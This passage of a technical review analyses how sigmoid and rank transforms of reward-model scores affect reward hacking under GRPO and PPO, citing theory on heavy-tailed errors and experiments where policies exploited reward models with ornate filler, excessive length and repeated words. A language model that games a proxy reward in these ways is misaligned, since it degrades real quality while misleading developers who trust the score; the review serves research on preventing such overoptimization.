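The rare exploit has the higher mean raw score because its occasional 20 outweighs its zeros. After the sigmoid, a score of 20 is only 0.27 higher than a score of 1, and in a pairwise comparison it counts as one win. The honest approach therefore does better on average under both transforms.

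That protection lasts only while the exploit is unreliable. The exploit gets a higher average reward than the honest approach once it succeeds in more than 5% of samples under mean scores, 46% under the sigmoid and 50% under ranks. GRPO also reinforces the individual responses that scored 20. If the policy can learn what those responses have in common, the exploit's success rate will rise, possibly past all three thresholds.

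In the second example, rank transforms favour the wrong option. A slight but reliable advantage, such as a judge's mild preference for a certain format, wins most comparisons against a large, real improvement that works less than half the time. The sigmoid is nearly linear for scores this small, so it still favours the real improvement.

GRPO's standardization already has some of the sigmoid's effect in small groups. Suppose the policy uses each approach in the first example half the time. About 66% of groups of eight contain no score of 20, and in those groups the honest responses get the positive advantages. In the other groups, standardization limits how much a 20 can contribute. On average, the update favours the honest approach even with raw scores. With groups of 64, only 4% lack a 20, and the average update favours the exploit. In the second example, raw scores in groups of eight favour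 the real gain, so at this group size standardized raw scores favour the right response in both examples, while ranks do so in only one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The strongest theoretical case for bounded rewards concerns extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into true quality plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can control the error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

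"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of all responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for any fixed c. These responses each score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q), where q is their original total probability. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

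For example, suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. The probability of scoring above 1,000 is then one in a billion. Raising it to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scoring above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t), the KL divergence would be close to 10 nats in both cases.

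Such a policy gives almost all the same responses as before, so its average true quality barely changes unless true quality is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow large.

Bounding the reward removes this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a small share of probability can change the average reward by no more than that share. Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise the average reward by at most about 0.012. The bound must apply to each response, as it does in PAR. Kwa and colleagues warn that taking the sigmoid of the average score instead would make matters worse, because the policy could reach nearly the maximum reward with almost no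 KL divergence and no gain in quality.

Bounding the reward can also do harm. A stock-trading agent should avoid rare, enormous losses, but a bounded reward penalizes them similarly to ordinary ones.

A second theorem in the same paper shows a failure that bounding the scores doesn't prevent. Suppose that, instead of using a KL penalty, we keep only the responses that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining responses falls back to its starting level. A threshold on the raw score keeps the same responses as the matching threshold on its sigmoid or rank, so the theorem applies to transformed scores too.

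Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using one model built on Pythia 1.4B and another, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama text looked roughly normal, which means light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

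The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the exploits in the theorem achieve large gains with little divergence. Two reward models are a small sample, but neither showed signs of the failure that bounding the scores prevents.

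A reward model can be exploited even when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This seems to conflict with the declines in quality reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones, so the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses. Sigmoid and rank transforms can't correct this because they keep the responses in the same order.

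### A cap on how far training can go

With a bounded reward, a KL penalty also limits how much likelier any response can become. Let u(y) be a reward between 0 and 1, π₀ the starting policy and β the weight on the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(u/β) over the starting policy's responses. No reward exceeds 1, so e^(u(y)/β) is at most e^(1/β). No reward is below 0, so every term in the average is at least 1, and so is Z. Therefore

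π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ e^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 the cap is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An exploit that the starting policy writes once in a million samples could reach a probability of at most 2.2%, but one that starts above one in 22,000 could approach 100%. At β = 0.005 the cap is e^200, or about 7 × 10^86, which is too large to matter in practice. Recipes that omit the KL penalty have no cap.

Like the derivation of the log-sigmoid, this one does not hold for GRPO, which standardizes rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's weight β by σ. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy concentrates on one response and σ falls. They also find that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty in effect penalizes a different quantity, the reverse KL divergence,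 which is the divergence of the starting policy from the trained one.

For a prompt with two possible answers, a stationary policy (one that further training would leave unchanged) gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided that answer's starting probability was above zero. At β = 0.1, this lower bound is 99%. If the higher-scoring answer started at one in a billion, it would become at least 990 million times more likely, far above the cap of 22,000. The bound doesn't depend on the gap between the two rewards, so shrinking that gap with a sigmoid would make no difference.

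This analysis ignores clipping of the policy update, and in practice a finite group would almost never contain such a rare answer. Still, it shows that a bounded reward does not give GRPO the protection one would expect from the cap. Switching to the ordinary KL divergence does not fix this on its own, because for small β the best policy still puts all its probability on the higher-scoring answer. Combining that switch with Dr. GRPO's removal of the division by the standard deviation essentially restores the original objective and the cap.

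### Groups of two

Standardizing the scores in a group of two keeps only which response scored higher. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO with groups of this size rewards a policy for its probability of beating a response from the previous policy. Apart from constants, this is the preference term in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences, so GRPO on raw scores is already a pairwise method when the group size is two.

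It also has the strengths and weaknesses of ranks in the two examples above. Let γ be the probability that one approach beats the other minus the probability that it loses, and let p₀ be its starting probability. For positive γ, its probability under the stationary policy is

p = ½ · [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ)p₀)].

The steady exploit worth 0.05 wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40%, so γ = 0.2. If β = 0.1 and the policy starts by using the exploit in 1% of responses, it ends up using the exploit in 51%. An exploit that won every comparison would go from 1% of responses to 90%.

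### Why the average win rate cannot rise

If a judge compares every pair in a group of G responses once, it makes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. Each comparison adds one win to the group's total, with a tie counting as half a win for each response. A response's win rate is its number of wins divided by G − 1, so the win rates in the group sum to G/2 and always average one half.

This is true for any judge and any policy, so the flat curve can't be used to judge training. The average soft win rate is also constant, because sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1. The variant from Zhu and colleagues, which also compares each response with itself, averages 0.6 in a group of five without ties and rises only if more responses tie. To see whether anything is changing, a trainer has to plot something else, such as the raw score or the win rate against a fixed set of responses.

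GRPO can learn even when no policy can change the average reward, and Gao and colleagues explain how. When rewards depend on the group, a response affects its own reward and the rewards of the other responses in the group. They call the second effect its externality. The gradient of the group's average reward gives both effects a weight of 1, but they prove that subtracting the group mean changes the externality's weight to −1/(G − 1).

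With win rates, any gain for one response is offset by losses for others, so the externality is the response's own reward with the sign reversed. The two cancel when added at equal weight, so the true gradient is zero. With GRPO's weights, they add up to G/(G − 1) times the response's own reward, which produces the amplification described earlier. Training therefore shifts the policy towards whatever wins, while the average reward stays the same.

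Gao and colleagues call the win rate in *Pref-GRPO* "harmless alone", meaning that the tournament distorts no other goal, since training could never raise the average win rate. A response that wins by exploiting the judge gets the same credit as one that deserves to win. Gao and colleagues also prove that in groups of more than two responses, the win-rate part of the update is not the gradient of any function of the policy. Training might therefore keep circling instead of settling if the judge's preferences form a cycle.

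Distortion does appear if the trainer adds a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, perhaps to stop all the responses from converging on one exploit. GRPO amplifies the win rate but keeps only 3/7 of the intended weight of a symmetric pairwise bonus in groups of eight, a third in groups of four and none in groups of two.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on a model with 9 billion parameters that chose among four options. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the errors in the four final probabilities summed to at most 0.018. They then trained the model, using groups of two, to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

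The corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08. It cannot replace GRPO when win rates are the only reward. In a group of three or more, removing any response leaves the average win rate of the others at one half, so Team-GRPO would give every response an advantage of zero.

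## Training experiments with sigmoid-bounded rewards

Group standardization undoes much of what a sigmoid does to the scores, so bounding the reward should help more under PPO, which has no response groups, than under GRPO. Fu and colleagues tested PAR under both. They also used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic, and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model. Their base models were Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base.

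### PPO on a small model

In the most detailed comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, and used the result as the starting policy. They trained a reward model from the same base on about 33,000 comparisons, and it scored the preferred response higher in about 70% of test pairs. PPO then ran for one epoch over the prompts, with a KL penalty weight of 0.005.

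With raw scores, the policy collapsed. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote ornate phrases about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". In a run on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, a user asked whether a trip to the Caribbean or Las Vegas would be more expensive. The policy's response praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices.

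The table gives results on two public benchmarks, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are win rates against the starting policy, adjusted for judges' tendency to favour longer responses. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10. Ten checkpoints were saved, one every tenth of an epoch, and the best checkpoint is the one that won most often on a separate set of 256 test prompts.

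| Method | AlpacaEval, end of epoch | AlpacaEval, best checkpoint | MT-Bench, end of epoch | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.56 | 1.0 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 5.06 | 1.3 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% | 4.88 | 1.3 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% | 4.73 | 1.2 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 4.82 | 1.7 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 70.5% | 1.93 | 2.2 |
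| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% | 1.51 | 3.5 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% | 1.36 | 4.1 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% | 1.45 | 2.1 |

Three of these methods change the reward model instead of transforming its scores. WARM averages the weights of five reward models that differ in random seed and learning rate. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and trains the policy on quality alone. This is meant to remove the incentive for length, but the trained policy wrote responses four times as long as the starting policy's. The regularized reward model has an extra term in its training loss.

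Clipping keeps every reward within one standard deviation of the running mean, but it failed as completely as using raw scores, so a bound alone is not enough. One likely reason is that clipping's limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped raw scores at fixed levels such as 5, and lower caps reduced exploitation.

Training with the log-sigmoid failed less severely. The resulting policy lost slightly more than half of its length-adjusted comparisons with the starting policy, but still beat it on MT-Bench.

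All the methods performed about equally well at their best checkpoints, with win rates between 69.0% and 72.2%. PAR's best checkpoint did slightly worse than the best checkpoint of the run on raw scores. It also did slightly worse than PAR's own final checkpoint, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise. Fu and colleagues list PAR's failure to improve peak performance as a limitation. PAR does widen the window in which stopping training still gives a good policy.

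Fu and colleagues also tuned the training settings to keep the proxy reward growing. This makes exploitation easier to study, but it probably also causes the run on raw scores to collapse sooner than it would for a developer who tuned for quality.

### The shape of the curve

Fu and colleagues propose that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first, then level off gradually. PAR follows both principles because its sigmoid is bounded and training begins near the steepest part of the curve.

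Experiments on the second principle compared several S-shaped curves, with and without first subtracting the reference score. Subtracting it gave higher win rates. One curve that rose slowly and then levelled off abruptly had lower win rates early in training and led to exploitation later, even with the reference score subtracted.

PAR needs very few reference responses. Runs with one reference per prompt had reward and win-rate curves similar to those of runs with ten, while a plain sigmoid with no reference did much worse. Without a reference, training may begin on a flat part of the sigmoid. A single reference takes little compute, and a developer can generate and score it before training because the starting policy does not change.

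The best evidence that the sigmoid's shape matters, and not only its bounds, comes from a second epoch of PPO. Fu and colleagues continued training with the three most successful methods, and win rates deteriorated for min-max scaling and WARM but held up for PAR. Min-max scaling also keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but it is linear, so an extra point of raw score adds the same reward anywhere in the range, whereas under PAR it adds less and less toward the top.

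A transform that levels off gradually does not make the reward model more accurate at high scores. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted probability that a response would beat the reference with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, after which the win rate dropped suddenly. That probability corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference, so the reward model became unreliable quite close to where training started. PAR performed better than the other transforms because it kept the policy from going far past that point.

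Exploitation began at a raw score of about 6 in the runs that used raw scores, clipping, the log-sigmoid, or the running mean and standard deviation. The PAR and min-max runs stayed at or below that score in the first epoch. Since the best checkpoints were also about equally good, the simplest explanation is that PAR kept the policy from reaching scores where the reward model fails. There is little sign that it improved the policy in any other way.

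The flattening of the sigmoid does not explain on its own why the policy stopped where it did. At a probability of 0.8, the slope is still 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum, so the policy could still increase its reward by going further.

### The critic and the KL penalty

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, whose loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual return. If the critic predicts 2 and the response scores 12, the squared error is 100. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the squared error is at most 1. A critic that has just been updated on a huge error predicts poorly for other responses, which makes their advantages wrong. PAR runs did have a smaller and steadier critic loss.

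They support this with a bound on the variance of the return, which takes three steps.

1. Assume that the reward at every token, including the KL penalty, lies between −1 and 1.
2. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far in the future it comes. The return then cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in size.
3. By Popoviciu's inequality, a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. Here w = 2/(1 − γ), so the variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

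With γ = 0.9, for example, the bound is 100, but the PPO runs used γ = 1, for which the bound is infinite. Without discounting, the reward's contribution to the return is the single PAR value at the end of the response. This value lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The KL penalty adds variance that a transform of the score does not limit.

A second theorem shows that the sigmoid has the lowest variance of any reward whose average equals the sigmoid. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of beating the reference. A developer could give a reward of 1 with 70% probability and 0 otherwise, or could give a reward of 0.7 every time. Both produce the same gradient on average, but the second is less noisy. This is a reason to use the probability as the reward instead of a random win or loss. The theorem does not cover raw scores or min-max scaling, because their averages are different,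 so it is not a reason to prefer the sigmoid over them.

Another possible reason PAR works under PPO is that it makes the KL penalty relatively stronger as scores rise. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the penalty matters more when a higher score adds less reward. At the reference score, the PAR reward rises by only 0.25 per point of raw score. Near that point, a penalty weight of 0.005 with PAR is equivalent to a weight of 0.02 with raw scores. Three points above the reference, the PAR reward rises by only 0.045 per point, and the equivalent weight is 0.11. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 without a sigmoid, the win rate went up and the proxy reward went down.

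The two linear transforms in the table support the idea that reward size matters. Min-max scaling and standardization by a running mean differ only in the constants they subtract and divide by, yet min-max ended with a win rate of 67.0% and standardization with 0.03%. Min-max divides by the whole range of scores, which is much larger than the standard deviation. If the range were 20 points, the equivalent penalty weight would be 0.1, while a standard deviation of 3 points would give only 0.015. After one epoch, min-max had achieved most of PAR's gain over the starting policy without any curve, so the sigmoid's shape can account for at most the remaining four points or so.

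A smaller reward also reduces the critic's errors, so this comparison does not separate the two explanations. The log-sigmoid results fit the critic explanation better. Well above the reference, the log-sigmoid's slope is almost the same as PAR's, so the KL penalty should restrain the policy about as much as it does under PAR. But the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still give the critic a large error. The log-sigmoid's reference is also harder to beat than PAR's, so the reward starts to flatten at a higher score, which may account for some of the difference.

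### GRPO on four models

Neither explanation applies to GRPO. It has no critic, and Fu and colleagues put its KL penalty in the loss, separate from the advantage. Standardization restores the advantages to their usual size, so PAR does not strengthen the penalty relative to the reward. The sigmoid therefore affects only the spacing of advantages within a group.

An earlier version of the paper tested GRPO on Gemma2-2B with UltraFeedback prompts and groups of five responses. Raw scores, min-max scaling and standardization gave similar curves, as expected from the algebra. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the proxy reward fell too, so Fu and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking. PAR did slightly better than the others in the later stages. Fu and colleagues concluded that GRPO probably avoided reward hacking because it has no critic.

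The current version adds GRPO runs on HH-RLHF for all four base models, with mixed results. On Llama3.1-8B with raw scores, the win rate against the starting policy fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward rose. This overoptimization occurred without a critic and erased nearly all of the improvement. With PAR, the win rate and the proxy reward also diverged, but the final win rate was about 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

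These win rates come from only 256 test prompts, so each has a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two runs is about 4 points on Llama and 3 on Qwen, if their results on individual prompts are independent. PAR's 10-point lead on Llama is therefore probably not due to the choice of test prompts, while its 3-point deficit on Qwen could easily be. These standard errors don't include any variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

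Fu and colleagues conclude from their results on the two Gemma models, Llama and Qwen that PAR works across models but is particularly useful for actor-critic methods, such as PPO and A2C, when the critic's estimates become unstable. This is a reasonable summary of the difference between algorithms. On Llama, changing the algorithm helped more than changing the reward. DPO reached a win rate of about 74%, while GRPO with raw scores reached 68% before declining.

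The Llama result also shows that their earlier explanation for GRPO's stability was incomplete, and a larger experiment suggests the same. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on raw Bradley–Terry scores. They used a GRPO variant with groups of 16 that, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The policy acted as a clinical counsellor in one task and wrote short stories in the other.

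The reward model's scores rose throughout both runs, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then declined. On MindEval, which tests mental health support conversations, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On a creative writing benchmark, the score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". These declines are much gentler than the collapse of Gemma2-2B under PPO. An unstable critic may make exploitation worse, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the critic's effect.

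Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, uses written penalties instead of a sigmoid. Every five training steps, a language model looks at 32 recent responses and writes a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks every response against the list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one that applies. The peak score on MindEval rose to 3.92 and the final score to 3.80. For creative writing, the peak was 62.1 and the final score was 60.5.

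The peak improved here, which PAR did not achieve under PPO. Unlike a sigmoid, which preserves the order of the scores, a penalty can move an exploit below an honest response that the reward model scored lower. PAR might still do better in this setting than under ordinary GRPO, because this setting omits the division by the standard deviation that would undo the sigmoid's flattening.

### An independent comparison

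In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used PAR as a baseline under GRPO. Their method identifies responses that push the policy in an unusual direction for the batch and replaces them with other responses to the same prompt. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on HH-RLHF, then trained them using groups of eight responses per prompt and scores from the reward model ArmoRM. A larger language model, Qwen-MAX, scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

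| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| GRPO with raw scores | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| GRPO with PAR | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 |

PAR performed slightly better than raw scores on both models. But GRPO with raw scores roughly doubled the judge's rating, so there was no collapse for PAR to prevent.

PAR's small lead probably does not come from the sigmoid either, because ArmoRM's scores in this experiment were tiny. The smaller model's average score was 0.051 before training and 0.084 after training on raw scores. Across a gap of 0.03, the sigmoid differs from a straight line by less than 0.01%, and group standardization cancels any straight-line transform. Unless Zhou and colleagues scaled up the scores before applying the sigmoid, PAR gave almost exactly the same advantages as raw scores.

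The experiment therefore provides little evidence about PAR, but it does show that PAR makes sense only if the reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a reward model's scores have a much narrower range, a developer would first have to multiply them by a suitable constant, and under GRPO the choice of constant determines whether PAR has any effect.

Zhou and colleagues also trained both models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PAR and raw scores are equivalent here, because any increasing transform is linear when there are only two possible rewards. The smaller model averaged 39.3% accuracy with PAR and 39.8% with raw scores, and the larger one averaged 55.0% with PAR and 54.8% with raw scores. These gaps of 0.5 and 0.2 points must therefore be variation between runs of the same method.

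In another test, Zhou and colleagues corrupted some of the rewards for the smaller model. They gave affected responses the highest score in the group if their true score was below the group's mean, and the lowest score if it was above. With 5% of the rewards corrupted, training on raw scores gave a final ArmoRM score of 0.0826, and training with PAR gave 0.0824. With 10% corrupted, the results were 0.0808 and 0.0814. A sigmoid could not have repaired these errors even with scores on a suitable scale, because a bad response given the group's highest score would still rank first.

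### Judges and early stopping

Fu and colleagues measured quality mainly with DeepSeek-V3, showing it each pair of responses in both orders to remove the advantage of coming first or second. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 examples by hand. This check is limited because they were not independent raters and the sample is small. If DeepSeek-V3 agreed with their labels 80% of the time, for instance, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

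The collapse under PPO is real, because no plausible bias in the judge could make a healthy policy win only 0.1% of its comparisons. However, a mild preference for longer responses in the judge could produce the three-point difference under GRPO, because the win rates on the 256 test prompts are not adjusted for length, unlike the AlpacaEval figures in the table.

PAR's reference responses cause a separate problem in GRPO. They come from the starting policy, so whole groups move onto the flat part of the sigmoid as the policy improves, and GRPO's standardization cancels most of the flattening. References from a more recent policy would keep the scores near the steep part, but PAR would then reward beating that policy, which is close to what within-group comparisons already do.

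Fu and colleagues see early stopping as the main practical use of PAR. Under PPO, a developer who stops training when the reward levels off gets a policy close to its peak, and stopping somewhat late does little harm. This is useful when checking quality directly is expensive. Early stopping is less dependable under GRPO. On Llama, the win rate was falling while the proxy reward was still rising, so a developer who waited for the reward to level off would have stopped too late.

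Checking quality regularly is an alternative. With 256 prompts and two orders of presentation, each check takes 512 calls to the judge, or 5,120 for the ten checkpoints in an epoch. In the PPO comparison, such checks were enough to find a checkpoint with a 70.5% win rate in the raw-score run, almost the same as PAR's 70.8% at the end of the epoch.

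## Training experiments with within-group ranks

A sigmoid shrinks the largest gaps between scores, while a rank transform discards the size of every gap. The case for discarding gap sizes is that developers train reward models on comparisons that record which of two responses is better, but not by how much. Choi and colleagues therefore argue that the order of the scores is more reliable than the gaps between them. Zhu and colleagues add that people can readily choose the better of two responses but often cannot give one an exact score.

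The gaps between Bradley–Terry scores do carry information, though. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, also train on rankings, but they prove that if raw scores are an increasing linear function of true quality, GRPO gives each response the same advantage as it would using true quality itself. Ranks would distort those advantages. Whether ranks help therefore depends on how inaccurate the gaps are in practice.

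### GOPO at equal steps and at equal reward

Choi and colleagues compared GRPO with GOPO, which spaces the advantages evenly from 2 for the top-ranked response to −2 for the lowest-ranked. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarization (TL;DR), chat (UltraChat) and instruction following (IFEval). The scores came from two reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

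GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won on most of these criteria won the comparison.

The raw score was higher under GOPO than under GRPO throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts, so ranking did not flatten the proxy reward curve.

The table gives GOPO's win rates against GRPO. The equal-step figures average all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. The last two columns show when GOPO reached the validation reward of GRPO's final policy, and its win rate against that policy at that point.

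| Model and task | Win rate at equal steps | Step at which GOPO matched GRPO's final reward | Win rate at equal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, TL;DR | 55% | 250 of 500 | 52% |
| 1.7B, UltraChat | 51% | not reported | not reported |
| 4B, TL;DR | 53% | 125 | 50% |
| 4B, UltraChat | 53% | 175 | 52% |
| 8B, TL;DR | 57% | 100 of 200 | 52% |
| 8B, UltraChat | 53% | 125 of 200 | 53% |

After the same number of training steps, GOPO has a modest lead. Individual win rates range from 46% to 62%, and 22 of the 168 are below 50%. Choi and colleagues write that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops, which overstates these results.

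GOPO's lead over GRPO almost disappears when the two are compared at equal proxy reward. GOPO reached GRPO's final reward in about half as many steps, but its policy at that point was about as good as GRPO's. Ranking seems to have sped up training without much changing what the policy learned. Faster training saves compute, but it does not protect against exploitation. If a reward model becomes unreliable above a certain score, as it did in the PPO experiments with PAR, a faster method will reach that score sooner.

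IFEval uses a program to check whether a response obeys constraints such as a ban on commas. With the 1.7B model, GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training. This comparison uses only the best checkpoints, so it would not show a later decline in scores.

The experiment could not show whether ranks delay or prevent overoptimization. Choi and colleagues stopped training the two larger models once GOPO's KL divergence reached the level that the 1.7B model had reached after 500 steps. No run was long enough for quality to collapse, and none used a reward model with a known flaw. The win rates compare the two policies at equal steps, so they would stay the same if both policies got worse at the same rate.

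### Longer steps

GOPO's speed may come partly from its larger advantages, whose mean square is 1.71 times GRPO's in groups of eight. Larger advantages produce larger gradients, which move the policy further. For a small step with gradient g and learning rate η, the KL divergence between the new and old policies is approximately

(η²/2) · gᵀFg,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. If noise dominates the gradient, each GOPO step therefore adds about 1.71 times as much divergence. The KL divergence did rise faster under GOPO.

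GRPO would take steps as long as GOPO's if its learning rate were 1.31 times as high, but Choi and colleagues did not run this control. If progress were proportional to step length, GRPO with the higher learning rate would reach its usual final reward in 76% of the usual number of steps. GOPO needed 50% to 63% in the three settings where the total number of steps is known, so longer steps could explain about half to two thirds of the reduction in steps.

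Adam complicates this estimate because it rescales each step, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying every advantage by 1.31. The larger advantages would then matter mainly because they reduce the relative weight of the KL penalty. A fairer test would put ranks and raw scores on the same scale. *RankBuffer* (2026) uses a suitable transform, which assigns responses evenly spaced rewards by rank and then applies GRPO's standardization.

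Choi and colleagues also argue that GOPO is more robust in large groups, because their upper bound on GRPO's gradient grows with √(log G) while their bound for GOPO stays fixed. The growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which treats every advantage in a group as if it were as large as the largest one. Standardized advantages have a mean square of 1, so their average absolute value cannot exceed 1. If no response's gradient has a norm above C before it is multiplied by the advantage, GRPO's gradient cannot have a norm above C at any group size. The same calculation gives GOPO a limit of 1.14C for groups of eight.

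Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS), from Zhu and colleagues, ranks responses in the same way as GOPO but gives them much smaller advantages. In a group of G responses without ties, GOPO's advantages are 4G/(G − 1) times as large as GPRS's, or about 4.6 times as large for groups of eight. The root mean square of GPRS's advantages is about 0.29, compared with 1 for GRPO's, so a KL penalty of the same weight is about 3.5 times as strong relative to the reward under GPRS as under GRPO.

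Zhu and colleagues report that GRPO fitted the reward model closely and raised the raw score sharply, while GPRS trained more steadily. Choi and colleagues found that ranks raised the score faster than GRPO did. The two experiments used different models and reward models, but the contrast suggests that how fast the raw score rises depends more on the scale of the advantages than on ranking.

### Signs of exploitation

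Zhu and colleagues looked for exploitation. They trained Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR and HH-RLHF, using 20% of each dataset for fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained policy with the fine-tuned model it started from. REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, normalizes rewards across a whole batch instead of within each group.

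| Method | TL;DR, Llama | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Llama | HH, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 51.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 52.5% | 57.6% | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| GPRS | 59.6% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 64.3% |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points in all four settings. In two of them, REINFORCE++ did almost as well as GPRS without using ranks, so some of GRPO's shortfall there may come from standardizing within each group rather than from using raw scores.

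The evidence of exploitation comes from the Llama runs on HH-RLHF. Under GRPO and REINFORCE++, raw scores rose while responses became excessively long and often repetitive. GPRS avoided this. REINFORCE++ won 65.4% of its comparisons and GPRS won 65.7%, so the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not penalize the longer responses much, if at all, and may have a length bias of its own. Zhu and colleagues say that the long, repetitive responses harmed quality, especially over more epochs, but they do not plot quality during training or compare the methods at equal reward or KL divergence.

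They also trained Pythia-2.8B with reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPRS's win rate varied less with reward model size than the other two methods' win rates did. This is evidence of robustness to weaker reward models, though a smaller model does not necessarily have a particular flaw that a policy can exploit.

The same paper proves that, with very large groups and no penalty for drift from the starting model, each GPRS update produces a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with the previous one. The reward model determines the winners, so the result also holds when a policy improves only at exploiting the reward model.

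In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) compared GOPO with GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight, using scores from a process reward model, which evaluates the steps of a solution as well as its result. GOPO averaged 37.1% accuracy across seven benchmarks and GRPO averaged 36.4%. GOPO was ahead on six of the benchmarks but trailed by four points on MATH500. Each method had only one training run, so the 0.7-point difference is not evidence that ranks improve accuracy.

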